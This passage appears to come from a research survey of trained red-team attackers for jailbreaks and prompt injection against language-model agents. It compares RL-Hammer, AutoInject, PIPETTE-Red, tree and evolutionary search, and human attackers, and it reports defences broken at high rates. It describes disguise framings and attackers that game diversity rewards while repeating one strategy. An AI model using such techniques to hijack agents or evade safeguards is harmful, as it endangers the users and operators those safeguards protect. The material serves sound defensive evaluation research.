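These runs couldn't show whether the learning target had caused the narrowing. A target that learns to refuse familiar attacks might leave the attacker with fewer attacks that work. In a second study, Tava therefore compared three runs with the same seed: one with a frozen target, one with co-training, and one with co-training at half the attacker's usual learning rate.

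| | Frozen target | Co-trained | Co-trained, half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Share of attacks that succeed after 12 updates | 61% | 50% | 16% |
| Share of attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 67% | 84% | 53% |

The attacker with the frozen target narrowed first, so narrowing doesn't require a target that learns. If anything, a learning target delays narrowing, perhaps because the attacker has to keep looking for new attacks as old ones stop working. By update 24, the frozen and co-trained runs differed by only 0.033, which is within the margin of error.

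More surprisingly, the co-trained attacker ended with a higher success rate against the original target than the other attacker, which had only ever faced that target. If that result holds up, some practice against a changing target could help even a tester who cares only about the original one. This is a single comparison, though, and single runs vary a lot. The ADRs of these two runs already differed by 0.16 before the co-trained target's first update.

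The gap at update 12 is harder to attribute to chance. Four co-trained runs at the full learning rate, including the three earlier ones, had ADRs of 0.70, 0.70, 0.76 and 0.89 at that stage, all well above the frozen run's 0.496. The 0.89 was unusually high, so the table probably exaggerates the typical gap.

At update 12, the attacker trained at the lower learning rate had lost almost none of its spread, but it had also learned very little. For a fairer comparison, Tava grouped the checkpoints by success rate. Where 40 to 50 percent of attacks succeeded, the average ADR was 0.75 at half the learning rate, 0.93 for ordinary co-training and 0.68 for the frozen target. Each average covers four checkpoints at most, but none of this suggests that slower training gives more variety at the same success rate.

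An easier precaution is to save the attacker at several points during training. After eight updates, the co-trained attacker could already achieve 92 percent of the goals within eight tries, and its ADR was 1.1. Later updates raised the success rate per attack, but the attacks lost their variety.

### Six possible causes

Tava tested six explanations for the narrowing, including the learning target. Two others concern how the program carries out updates. The random choice of attacks for each update can't have caused the narrowing by favouring one type, because the chosen attacks were 98 to 101 percent as spread out as the full set. A few very large updates can't be the main cause either, because the half-rate run had only small updates and still lost 30 percent of its spread. However, the frozen run had the largest early spikes in update size, which may have helped start its narrowing.

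The fourth explanation is that the measure is misleading, and length accounts for part of the effect here too. Adjusting for length raised the final ADRs to 0.57 for the frozen target, 0.68 for co-training and 0.84 for the run at half the learning rate, where it removed about half of the apparent loss.

As a second check on the measure, Tava counted the three-word sequences that attacks on each goal had in common. This overlap was tiny throughout, so it showed no narrowing. Yet late in the frozen run, between 80 and 92 percent of all attacks began with the same four words. A language model can easily rephrase everything after the opening, so a tester who checks only for repeated wording could miss the problem.

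The two remaining explanations work together. The first is that attacks resembling past successes succeed more often. For every attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous round. If that neighbour had succeeded, the new attack's success rate was 13 to 14 percentage points higher over updates 2 to 12, and 10 to 14 points higher after that. The advantage was about the same in all three runs and didn't shrink noticeably after the target was retrained.

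Second, the reward amplifies this advantage. Successful attacks were closer together than attacks in general in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, including the first. An update that makes successful attacks more likely therefore pulls the attacker towards a narrower range of attacks.

In the last six updates of the frozen run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 60 percent of the time and all others 47 percent, the rates used in the example of styles A and B. In the co-trained run, attacks with the common opening had above-average advantages at first. Once the opening had spread, its advantage was close to zero and attacks without it averaged between −0.12 and −0.18, so the attacker was learning to avoid alternatives that still worked about half the time.

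This account fits the records, but Tava didn't test it by changing the reward or measure whether an update makes attacks similar to the rewarded ones more likely. A rougher check gave weak support. In the three earlier runs, an attack family's overrepresentation among the successes hardly predicted its growth in the next round, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01.

The cause of the advantage is also unknown. The target may be weak to certain framings, or the HarmBench classifier may be more likely to label some replies harmful. An attacker that keeps writing the same kind of attack may also get better at it. Scoring the same stored attacks with a second judge would help separate these possibilities without any new training. The evidence comes from one run per setting, one judge and one embedding model, with no human check of the labels.

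### Paying for novelty

Researchers were trying to prevent repetition well before GRPO became the usual method. The simplest remedy is a novelty bonus. Hong and colleagues (2024) gave higher rewards to attacks that differed from earlier ones, measured by shared wording and by similarity of embeddings. They also rewarded randomness in the attacker's choice of words. The tester has to decide how heavily to weight novelty relative to success. If the bonus is too small, it won't change the attacker's behavior, and if it is too large, the attacker can get a high reward for novel attacks that fail.

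*DiveR-CT* (2024) treats success as a constraint instead of an objective. Training maximises novelty as long as the attacks are harmful enough to pass a threshold. Above the threshold, a slightly more successful attack gets no extra reward, so the attacker has much less incentive to abandon a good attack for a marginally better one.

Another approach replaces maximisation altogether. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*, used generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which train a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

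$$\pi(x) \propto R(x)$$

If styles A and B were single attacks with rewards of 0.60 and 0.47, this rule would give them 56 and 44 percent of the probability, so neither would disappear. The actual reward also favours fluent text. But the rule applies to individual texts, not strategies. A strategy with a hundred times as many possible wordings as another would get roughly a hundred times as much probability, so a model can follow the rule exactly and still write mostly one kind of attack.

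Beutel and colleagues had their attacker write a series of attacks for the same goal while seeing its earlier attempts, and rewarded each attack for differing from the previous ones. They also tried to remove the goal's influence from the embeddings, so that the attacker would earn the reward for a new style rather than a new topic. This comes closer to rewarding a new strategy, but it still measures difference as distance between text embeddings.

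### How attackers game a diversity reward

Wen and colleagues tested what a modern attacker does with such rewards. Their RL-Hammer attacker normally converges on one template, so they added a reward for variety, using a different measure each time. The table shows how similar the resulting attacks were, with lower numbers meaning more variety:

| Reward added for | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to GPT-4o-mini | Attack success |
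|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Low embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Low similarity according to GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Low word overlap and low embedding similarity | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

When Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same strategy throughout, even though every reward had greatly improved its own measure and the attacks worked almost as often as before. The attacker rewarded for low word overlap had changed capital letters and swapped words. The one rewarded for different embeddings had put a random, irrelevant question in front of its usual attack.

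Judging an attacker by a measure it wasn't trained on gives only partial protection. It would have exposed the attacker trained on word overlap, because the embeddings of its attacks became slightly more alike. But the irrelevant questions also distorted GPT-4o-mini's similarity ratings, which that attacker had never trained against. The rating fell from 0.96 to 0.01 even though the attacker's strategy hadn't changed. A tester who relied on these two measures would have missed the problem, but reading a few dozen attacks would have revealed it in minutes.

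### Why more randomness is not enough

Another option is to keep the attacker's word choices random, without measuring its attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper, reports that its attacker was settling on a few framings, and it tests two ways to keep the entropy of the attacker's word choices high.

The first was an entropy bonus adapted from PISmith and applied only to the first five tokens, on the theory that the opening determines the strategy. The bonus was hard to tune. With a maximum weight of 0.1, entropy stayed moderate, but with 0.15 the bonus overwhelmed the reward and the attacks became incoherent.

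The second method, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), adds no bonus. It estimates whether training on each token would raise or lower the entropy, then rescales the two groups of tokens so that their effects cancel. The researchers trained three otherwise identical attackers for 200 steps and sampled eight attacks per goal from each:

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
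| Final entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Word overlap between attacks | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO changed little, apparently because the effects were already close to balanced. The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered success by about ten points. Without a remedy, the attacker nearly always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, it also used documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work.

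The researchers consider this variety superficial because every version still wraps the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Whether it is superficial depends on how finely one divides strategies. In Tava's scheme, a novel would count as hypothetical framing and a training course probably as contextual manipulation. These are separate families, and a target might well resist one better than the other. The bonus may therefore have achieved more than the researchers think, although a ten-point loss is large.

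The bonus worked much better in PISmith itself, but there it was used to help the attacker find its first successes. It is weakest once successes are common, which is when the attacker starts to repeat itself.

A tester can also put the variety into the attacker's instructions. Padmakumar and colleagues had a large model list specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise a request, then combined these into 36,220 training prompts for the attacker. A prompt that names a disguise makes it harder for the attacker to keep using the same one. The ten adapters that Ziakas and colleagues trained, each with its own style, serve a similar purpose. Both methods produce variety among strategies that a person or model has already listed, but give the attacker less incentive to find new ones.

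### Repeated injections as training data

Repetition should do the most harm when the attacks are used to train the target, since a target can't learn to resist attacks it never sees. The Microsoft researchers suspect that repetition limited their defender in this way during co-training. The defender improved greatly on some benchmarks but less on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks unlike those their attacker wrote.

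In November 2026, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on an experiment in which agents trained on more attacks came out easier to hijack. The study behind the news report is by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*. It measured how well the successful attacks from one attacker prepare a target for different attacks:

1. RL-Hammer and PISmith each trained an attacker for 250 steps against a small open model, on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal.
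2. He and colleagues kept every injection that worked at any point in training.
3. They retrained the model on each collection, either by having it imitate correct behaviour (supervised training) or by reinforcement learning.
4. They tested each retrained model on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attack methods absent from the training data. One used prewritten injections that imitate the formatting of a chat. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, could make about 250 attempts per task.

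Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith looked like the better attacker. It succeeded at least once on 68.8 percent of the pairs, compared with 33.4 percent for RL-Hammer, and collected 7,132 working injections to RL-Hammer's 4,282. The next table gives the success rate of whichever test attack did best against each retrained model. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, an attacker that He and colleagues designed themselves:

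| Model and type of retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collections produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer. But there were only 40 tasks, and three of the four differences were just one or two tasks. The fourth was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and a gap of that size would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally robust. Zorz points out that the 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose ones on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

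Surprisingly, PISmith's extra 2,850 successes against Qwen3-4B brought no consistent benefit, but the results don't establish that more attacks make a defence worse.

He and colleagues think the extra attacks mostly repeated known strategies. To check, they measured how well the strategies in each collection could explain the prewritten test injections, on a scale from 0 to 1. Although the attackers kept collecting successes, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stopped improving after about the first 50 steps and fell in places.

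### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE-Red uses the same measure as a reward. It tries to pay for a new way of redirecting the agent, and not for new wording:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it draws the agent away from the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An embedding model converts the descriptions into vectors. A method called sparse dictionary learning then finds a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to approximate them.
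3. When a new attack succeeds, the program finds the known strategies that come closest to its description.
4. Another language model grades how fully those strategies explain the attack. The program rescales the grade to a number $E$ between 0 and 1.

The attacker then receives an additional reward of

$$r_{\text{coverage}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful attack that known strategies explain completely earns no extra reward, and one that they explain only a quarter of earns 0.75. Multiplying by $s$ prevents the attacker from collecting the reward for strange text that doesn't work. The program also rebuilds its set of strategies at regular intervals and keeps the old ones. With a fixed set, the attacker could find one new strategy and earn the bonus for it indefinitely. If the program forgot old strategies, the attacker could cycle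 through them.

The best evidence that this helps comes from the retrained models. Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks produced the most robust model in all four comparisons. Against Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red succeeded on about as many pairs as PISmith (70.5 percent) and collected only slightly more injections (8,299). Yet after reinforcement learning, the best test attack hijacked the model trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks in 8 of the 40 tasks, compared with 19 for the model trained on PISmith's. The number of attacks can hardly explain that difference. He et al. note that the attackers also differed in how they sampled, and they don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

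PIPETTE-Red also scored higher on the explanation measure, at about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. This is weaker evidence, because the attacker had trained on grades produced the same way, and He and colleagues haven't compared the grader's judgements with people's. Describing only the parts of an injection that redirect the agent should defeat the trick of adding irrelevant questions. But the attacker could still learn to write familiar attacks that the two language models describe as new, and a tester would have to read the attacks to tell whether it had.

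## How trained attackers compare with other ways of finding attacks

Attacks can also be found without training an attacker, by sampling many times from a model not trained to attack, searching for a better attack text for a single goal, or paying people to write attacks. In most published comparisons, the trained attacker does better, often by a wide margin. But few comparisons give both sides the same resources, and the margin is usually smaller in those that do.

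### What a fair comparison holds equal

- **Access to the target.** GCG needs the target's gradients, whereas AutoInject, the method from Chen and colleagues, needs only the outcome of each attack.
- **Queries to the target.** Attacks sent during training count as much as attacks sent during a search.
- **Calls to other models.** Wen and colleagues send every training attack to a second, easier target as well. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies which attack from a fixed library to try next, and counts the overhead of choosing as well as the cost of running the attack.
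- **Attempts at test time.** An attack that works 1 percent of the time will work at least once in 260 independent attempts 93 percent of the time.
- **Goals.** Both methods should face the same goals, and the trained attacker shouldn't have practised on them unless the other method could too.
- **Scorer.** A lenient scorer favours whichever method produces more near misses.

### One attacker for many goals, or a fresh start for each

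RL-Hammer, the recipe from Wen and colleagues, trains one attacker for many goals. GCG, tree search and evolutionary search usually start afresh for each goal, and so does AutoInject in its main experiments. The table shows how many attacks each approach sends to its main target:

| Method | Calculation | Total | Per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 310 goals × 8 attacks × 40 passes | 99,200 | 320 |
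| Tava, each run | 96 goals × 16 attacks × 24 updates | 36,864 | 384 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 goals × 12 attacks × 50 rounds | 2,400 | 12 each time a goal comes up |
| AutoInject | One pair of user task and attacker's goal | Up to 260 | Up to 260 |
| Evolutionary search in *The Attacker Moves Second* | One scenario | Up to 800 | Up to 800 |

Including the easy target doubles RL-Hammer's total to 198,400. RL-Hammer and Tava's attackers use about as many attacks per goal as the methods that start over for each goal, but once trained, they may need only one or two attempts on the next one.

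### How tree search and evolutionary search work

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several attacks at once and drops the weak ones:

1. An attacker model writes several revisions of each surviving attack. It can read the earlier attempts, the target's replies and their scores.
2. A judge model discards revisions that have drifted away from the goal, before they reach the target.
3. The program sends the remaining attacks to the target, and the judge scores the results.
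4. If no attack has succeeded, the program keeps the highest-scoring ones and starts another round.

If the program keeps ten attacks and writes four revisions of each, a round can take 40 calls to the target, 40 to the attacker model and 80 to the judge. A comparison that counts only calls to the target would leave out three quarters of the total.

Evolutionary search keeps a larger store of attacks. The version in *The Attacker Moves Second* follows the MAP-Elites algorithm. It maintains several populations, or islands, and sorts the attacks in each into a grid by length and diversity. Each cell keeps only its best attack, so a short attack can survive without outscoring a long one. In each round, a language model (the mutator) reads some of the stored attacks with their scores and writes eight new ones.

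The program runs these attacks against the target, and a critic model rates the results from 1 to 10. The researchers added the critic because success or failure alone would not show which failed attacks to develop. They also tried a simpler version with a single population and doubt the choice of algorithm matters much.

### AutoInject against GCG and search

Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with other methods on 80 AgentDojo pairs, using two small open models as targets. The table gives success rates in percent:

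| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| GCG | 23.0 | 20.2 |
| Random mutation | 30.0 | 26.3 |
| TAP | 36.6 | – |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| AutoInject | 42.5 | 35.0 |

On Qwen3-4B, AutoInject succeeded on two more pairs than evolutionary search and about five more than TAP. The 95 percent confidence interval for AutoInject's success rate runs from 32 to 53 percent, so 80 pairs are too few to separate these three methods. GCG's interval runs from 15 to 33 percent, which makes AutoInject's lead over GCG more convincing.

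The paper describes the query budgets as equivalent, but the GCG and TAP results come from the earlier study by Hofer and colleagues. Their GCG runs tested 204,800 candidates each, compared with at most 260 queries for AutoInject. Most GCG candidates need only a loss calculation, whereas each AutoInject query runs the whole agent, so the two counts are not directly comparable. The paper's abstract reports significant improvements over GCG and TAP "across production models", but the comparison covers only these two open models. The significance tests in its appendix cover fixed templates and random mutation, not GCG or TAP.

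The comparison with random mutation is much larger. Both methods use the same scoring and up to 260 queries per pair, but random mutation trains nothing. Except for Claude, where the test used 144 banking pairs, these results cover all 949 AgentDojo pairs:

| Target | Best fixed template | Random mutation | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6 | 34.0 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
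| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6 | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7 | 7.6 | 12.6 |

AutoInject's lead over the templates is statistically significant on all four models in the main comparison, but the comparison is unfair because AutoInject gets up to 260 attempts per pair, while each template is a fixed text and gets one. Random mutation more than doubles the best template's success rate on four of the six targets, so much of the gain over templates comes from making many attempts.

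Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with random mutation using McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where exactly one method succeeded. AutoInject's lead was significant on Gemini 2.5 Flash (p < 0.0001) and on Claude (p = 0.016), where it had 18 successes to random mutation's 11. On GPT-4.1-nano, the gap was 3 points and the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Plain repeated sampling

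The most useful baseline is AutoInject without training or the comparison model. This amounts to plain repeated sampling: the untrained attacker writes suffixes, and the program keeps the best. Combining several of the paper's results gives a comparison on the 144 banking pairs with GPT-5-nano as the target:

| Method, with up to 260 queries per pair | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 13.9% |
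| Random mutation | 16.0% |
| Repeated sampling | 17.4% |
| Training without the comparison model | 25.0% |
| Full AutoInject | 36.6% |

Neither search did better than repeated sampling. Full AutoInject clearly did better, since its confidence interval (29 to 45 percent) lies above the one for repeated sampling (12 to 24 percent). Training therefore helped on this target when the number of target queries was equal. But on GPT-4.1-nano, repeated sampling succeeded on about nine pairs in ten, so a tester has little reason to train an attacker against a target that weak.

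The evolutionary search in this comparison was a reduced version of the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the mutator, allowed 800 queries and gave its critic access to the target's output. Chen and colleagues used the same small model as AutoInject's attacker for the mutator, allowed 260 queries and gave the critic no access to the output. At eight attacks per round, 260 queries allow about 32 rounds, which is six or seven for each of the five islands.

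Matching the models isolates the effect of training, but it puts search at a disadvantage because training can improve a small model, while a search relies on what its mutator can already do. In practice, a tester would run a search with the strongest model available. Chen and colleagues accept that the stronger mutator probably explains part of the original search's better results.

### AutoInject against RL-Hammer

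Chen and colleagues also trained AutoInject and RL-Hammer against GPT-5-nano and tested the resulting attacks on eight pairs from all four AgentDojo environments. AutoInject's suffixes did significantly better than RL-Hammer's attacks on four other models. They succeeded 55.8 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where RL-Hammer never succeeded, and 48.3 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini, where RL-Hammer succeeded 25 percent of the time. On GPT-5-nano itself, RL-Hammer succeeded 25 percent of the time and AutoInject 10 percent. All of RL-Hammer's successes there were on the two banking pairs, which resembled its training tasks.

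In another test, the attacker's goal stayed the same across 16 banking tasks. AutoInject had the higher average on all four models, but the difference was significant only on GPT-4o-mini (45 percent against 22.9 percent).

The query budgets make this result hard to interpret. RL-Hammer trained with 3,900 queries, about 4 percent of its original schedule, so it may have been undertrained. AutoInject nominally used fewer, with up to 260 queries on each of five pairs. But Chen and colleagues chose those five because AutoInject had succeeded most often on them, so it must have run on other pairs too. If they chose from all 144 banking pairs, the selection could have taken up to 37,440 queries, nearly ten times RL-Hammer's budget.

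### RL-Hammer against GCG and handwritten prompts

Wen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer on 100 held-out InjecAgent cases. The table includes three versions of their attacker, with success rates in percent:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent's default prompt | 31 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| InjecAgent's enhanced prompt | 46 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Untrained attacker | 25 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
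| GCG | 32 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| RL-Hammer, trained on Llama only | 100 | 43 | 2 | 0 |
| RL-Hammer, trained on Llama and Meta-SecAlign-8B | 98 | 98 | 41 | 11 |
| RL-Hammer, trained on Llama and GPT-4o | 98 | 14 | 94 | 98 |

The largest gap in attack success rate on GPT-4o is between GCG, at 1 percent, and RL-Hammer, at 98 percent, but the two methods had very different access to the model. GCG needs gradients, which aren't available for GPT-4o, so Wen and colleagues used strings it had optimized on open models. RL-Hammer's training schedule allowed about 99,000 attacks on GPT-4o itself.

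A fairer comparison uses RL-Hammer attackers that were also not trained against GPT-4o. The one trained on Llama alone had a success rate of 0 percent, no better than GCG. Adding Meta-SecAlign-8B to its training raised the rate to 11 percent on GPT-4o and 41 percent on GPT-4o-mini, so transfer depended heavily on the training targets.

The evidence for RL-Hammer is stronger on Meta-SecAlign-8B, where GCG could use gradients. The attacker trained only on Llama succeeded against this model 43 percent of the time, twice GCG's rate.

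The untrained attacker had only one attempt per case, so its results are little evidence of how it would do with repeated sampling. RL-Hammer's schedule used 320 attacks per training goal. An untrained attacker with a success rate of 0.3 percent would probably score zero with one attempt at each of 100 cases, but with 320 independent attempts per goal, it would succeed on 62 percent of goals. Wen and colleagues didn't test the untrained attacker with repeated attempts.

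The RL-Hammer paper also compares its attacker with Jailbreak-R1, another attacker trained with GRPO, on 104 AdvBench goals. The HarmBench classifier scored both attackers. RL-Hammer succeeded on 99 percent of the goals against GPT-4o and 97 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With one attempt per goal, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 9.6 percent against GPT-4o and 1 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ten attempts, those rates rose to 47.1 and 2.9 percent. However, RL-Hammer presumably trained against these two targets, as in the main experiments, while Jailbreak-R1 trained against other models. The gap may therefore come more from training against the tested models than from the training recipe.

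### Four kinds of attack against twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second*, written in October 2025 by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tests gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and people against twelve published defences. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work:

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
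|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasises the user's task in the prompt | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | GCG | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters out suspected attacks | Search | Above 90% |
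| PIGuard | Filters out suspected attacks | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero, so the study is strong evidence that testing with fixed lists of attacks or weak optimisers overstates robustness. It doesn't rank the methods, because reinforcement learning and search were never used against the same defence. RPO was the only defence attacked with two automated methods, and their results were nearly equal.

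The results also don't show what an attacker can learn from a success flag alone. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, the reward combined the HarmBench classifier's score with the probability the target assigned to a harmful reply. For StruQ, it used only the probability of the desired text. The attacker could also revise each attack over five rounds after reading the target's output and its score. It had 32 of these sessions per example, which required at least 160 target queries.

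The search results depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, success ranged from 47 to 81 percent across the defences and was 75 percent with no defence. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, search succeeded 96 percent of the time and AutoInject 21.9 percent. These two figures aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues had picked particularly hard tasks, but a search with a strong mutator and good feedback may well beat a small trained attacker.

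The study's human attackers took part in a competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled each attack. In the 29 scenarios tested with both human attackers and search, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while search succeeded in 69 percent of them using up to 800 queries.

That comparison is between many people and a single search run. If 100 people each had a 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 99 percent of the time. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75 percent of them, roughly two more scenarios than search, and the other two did worse than search. The researchers expect that several independent search runs would also do better than one, because results varied a lot between runs.

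### Revising attacks with the same number of queries

Repeated sampling makes no use of what the attacker could learn from its failures. In the OpenAI paper *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving an untrained attacker the same number of target queries in two set-ups. The attacker made independent attempts in the first set-up, and in the second it revised its attack after seeing how the target responded to each attempt.

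Revising attacks produced more successes than sampling them independently with the same number of queries, and the gap grew with the query budget. The revising attacker also received feedback from judge models and the target's token probabilities, so it had more information as well as a better procedure. Researchers should therefore compare a trained attacker with an untrained one that can revise its attacks, since independent sampling is easier to beat.

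GPT-Red learned to attack a varied group of models, some of which were learning to resist it. It succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 on scenarios from a prompt-injection competition when both could revise their attacks and call the target the same number of times. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so the gain probably comes from the training.

On ten data-theft tasks, Wallace and colleagues instead compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 when both had used the same number of tokens. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This fits the AutoInject results, where training also mattered most on hard targets.

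Neither comparison includes the training of GPT-Red, which took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds with probability $p_0$ on each attempt, and a trained one with probability $p_1$. If attempts are independent, the first success takes $1/p_0$ attempts on average without training and $1/p_1$ with it. For $n$ goals and $T$ training attacks, training reduces the total number of attacks when

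$$n\left(\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p_1}\right) > T$$

With $p_0 = 0.02$, $p_1 = 0.70$ and $T = 100{,}000$, the untrained attacker needs 50 attempts per goal and the trained one needs 1.4. Training saves 48.6 attempts per goal, so the savings equal the attempts used in training after about 2,060 goals, nearly twice the number of cases in InjecAgent.

The saving depends mostly on $p_0$, as measured results show:

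| Attacker and test | Before training | After training | Attempts saved per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, new kinds of goal (Padmakumar and colleagues) | 20.9% | 37.8% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench (*Learning to Attack and Defend*) | 33.0% | 79.5% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HarmBench (*Learning to Attack and Defend*) | 0.5% | 71.0% | 199 |

The two attackers from *Learning to Attack and Defend* each trained for 200 steps with groups of eight attacks. If the batch size of four refers to goals, each attacker made 6,400 attacks during training. It would then take about 3,600 goals for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 32 for Qwen3.5-9B, to save as many attacks as training used.

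The second figure is misleading, however, because Qwen3.5-9B was a very poor attacker before training, and a tester could have used the untrained Qwen2.5-14B instead. Compared with that model, the trained Qwen3.5-9B saves only 1.6 attempts per goal. The right value for $p_0$ comes from the best untrained attacker available, which may not be the one the tester plans to train.

Search can be even harder to beat. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, search broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario when the model had no added defence, with a median of 13 queries. If the average were also 13, an attacker trained with 100,000 attacks would need fewer total queries than search, including training, only after about 8,600 goals. Compared with a method that used AutoInject's full 260 queries for every goal, it would need fewer after about 390 goals.

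The formula also treats all goals as equally hard, which can make training look worse than it is. If half the goals have a 3.9 percent chance per attempt and the other half 0.1 percent, the average is still 2 percent, but the untrained attacker needs an average of 513 attempts per goal instead of 50. If the trained attacker still succeeds 70 percent of the time on every goal, training saves more attempts than it uses after about 200 goals. Such differences in difficulty are common. At Jailbreak-R1's single-attempt rate of 9.6 percent, ten independent attempts on equally hard goals would succeed 64 percent of the time, but the measured rate was 47 percent.

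An untrained attacker may never succeed on some goals. Its expected number of attempts on those goals is then infinite, so if training makes them reachable, the benefit can't be measured in queries saved. The trained attacker may also have goals it never achieves, because a 70 percent success rate can mean that it always succeeds on 70 percent of goals and never on the rest. A tester can handle both problems by giving each method the same total budget, including training, and counting how many goals it achieves.

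Queries also differ in price, and the formula leaves out judges and other helper models. It counts only the first success on each goal, so an attacker that repeats one trick looks as good as one that finds many.

Finally, the provider may replace the target before the tester has used the attacker on 2,060 goals. If the attacker fails on the new version, the tester has to pay for training again. Methods that start afresh for each goal avoid this risk because they have no upfront training cost.

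## What a trained attacker's success rate says about the target

A success rate describes an attacker and a target together. Suppose attacker $A$ succeeds against target $M$ at a rate of $p(A, M)$. A developer usually wants to know how high that rate could go with the best possible attacker:

$$V(M) = \max_A\, p(A, M)$$

$V(M)$ is the maximum success rate over all attackers with the same access and query budget, so any one attacker's measured rate is a lower bound on it, apart from sampling error. If an attacker succeeds 72 percent of the time, $V(M)$ is at least 72 percent, subject to that error. A rate of zero is compatible with any value of $V(M)$, because a better attacker might succeed every time.

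Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a setting that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this agent, and that attack worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

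After 720 failures, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4 percent, or 4 percent if each scenario's ten runs count as one result. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones the firm used. Rehberger's web page got the agent to run the attacker's code through the agent's own ordinary steps, without telling it to do anything harmful.

### When a success proves a weakness

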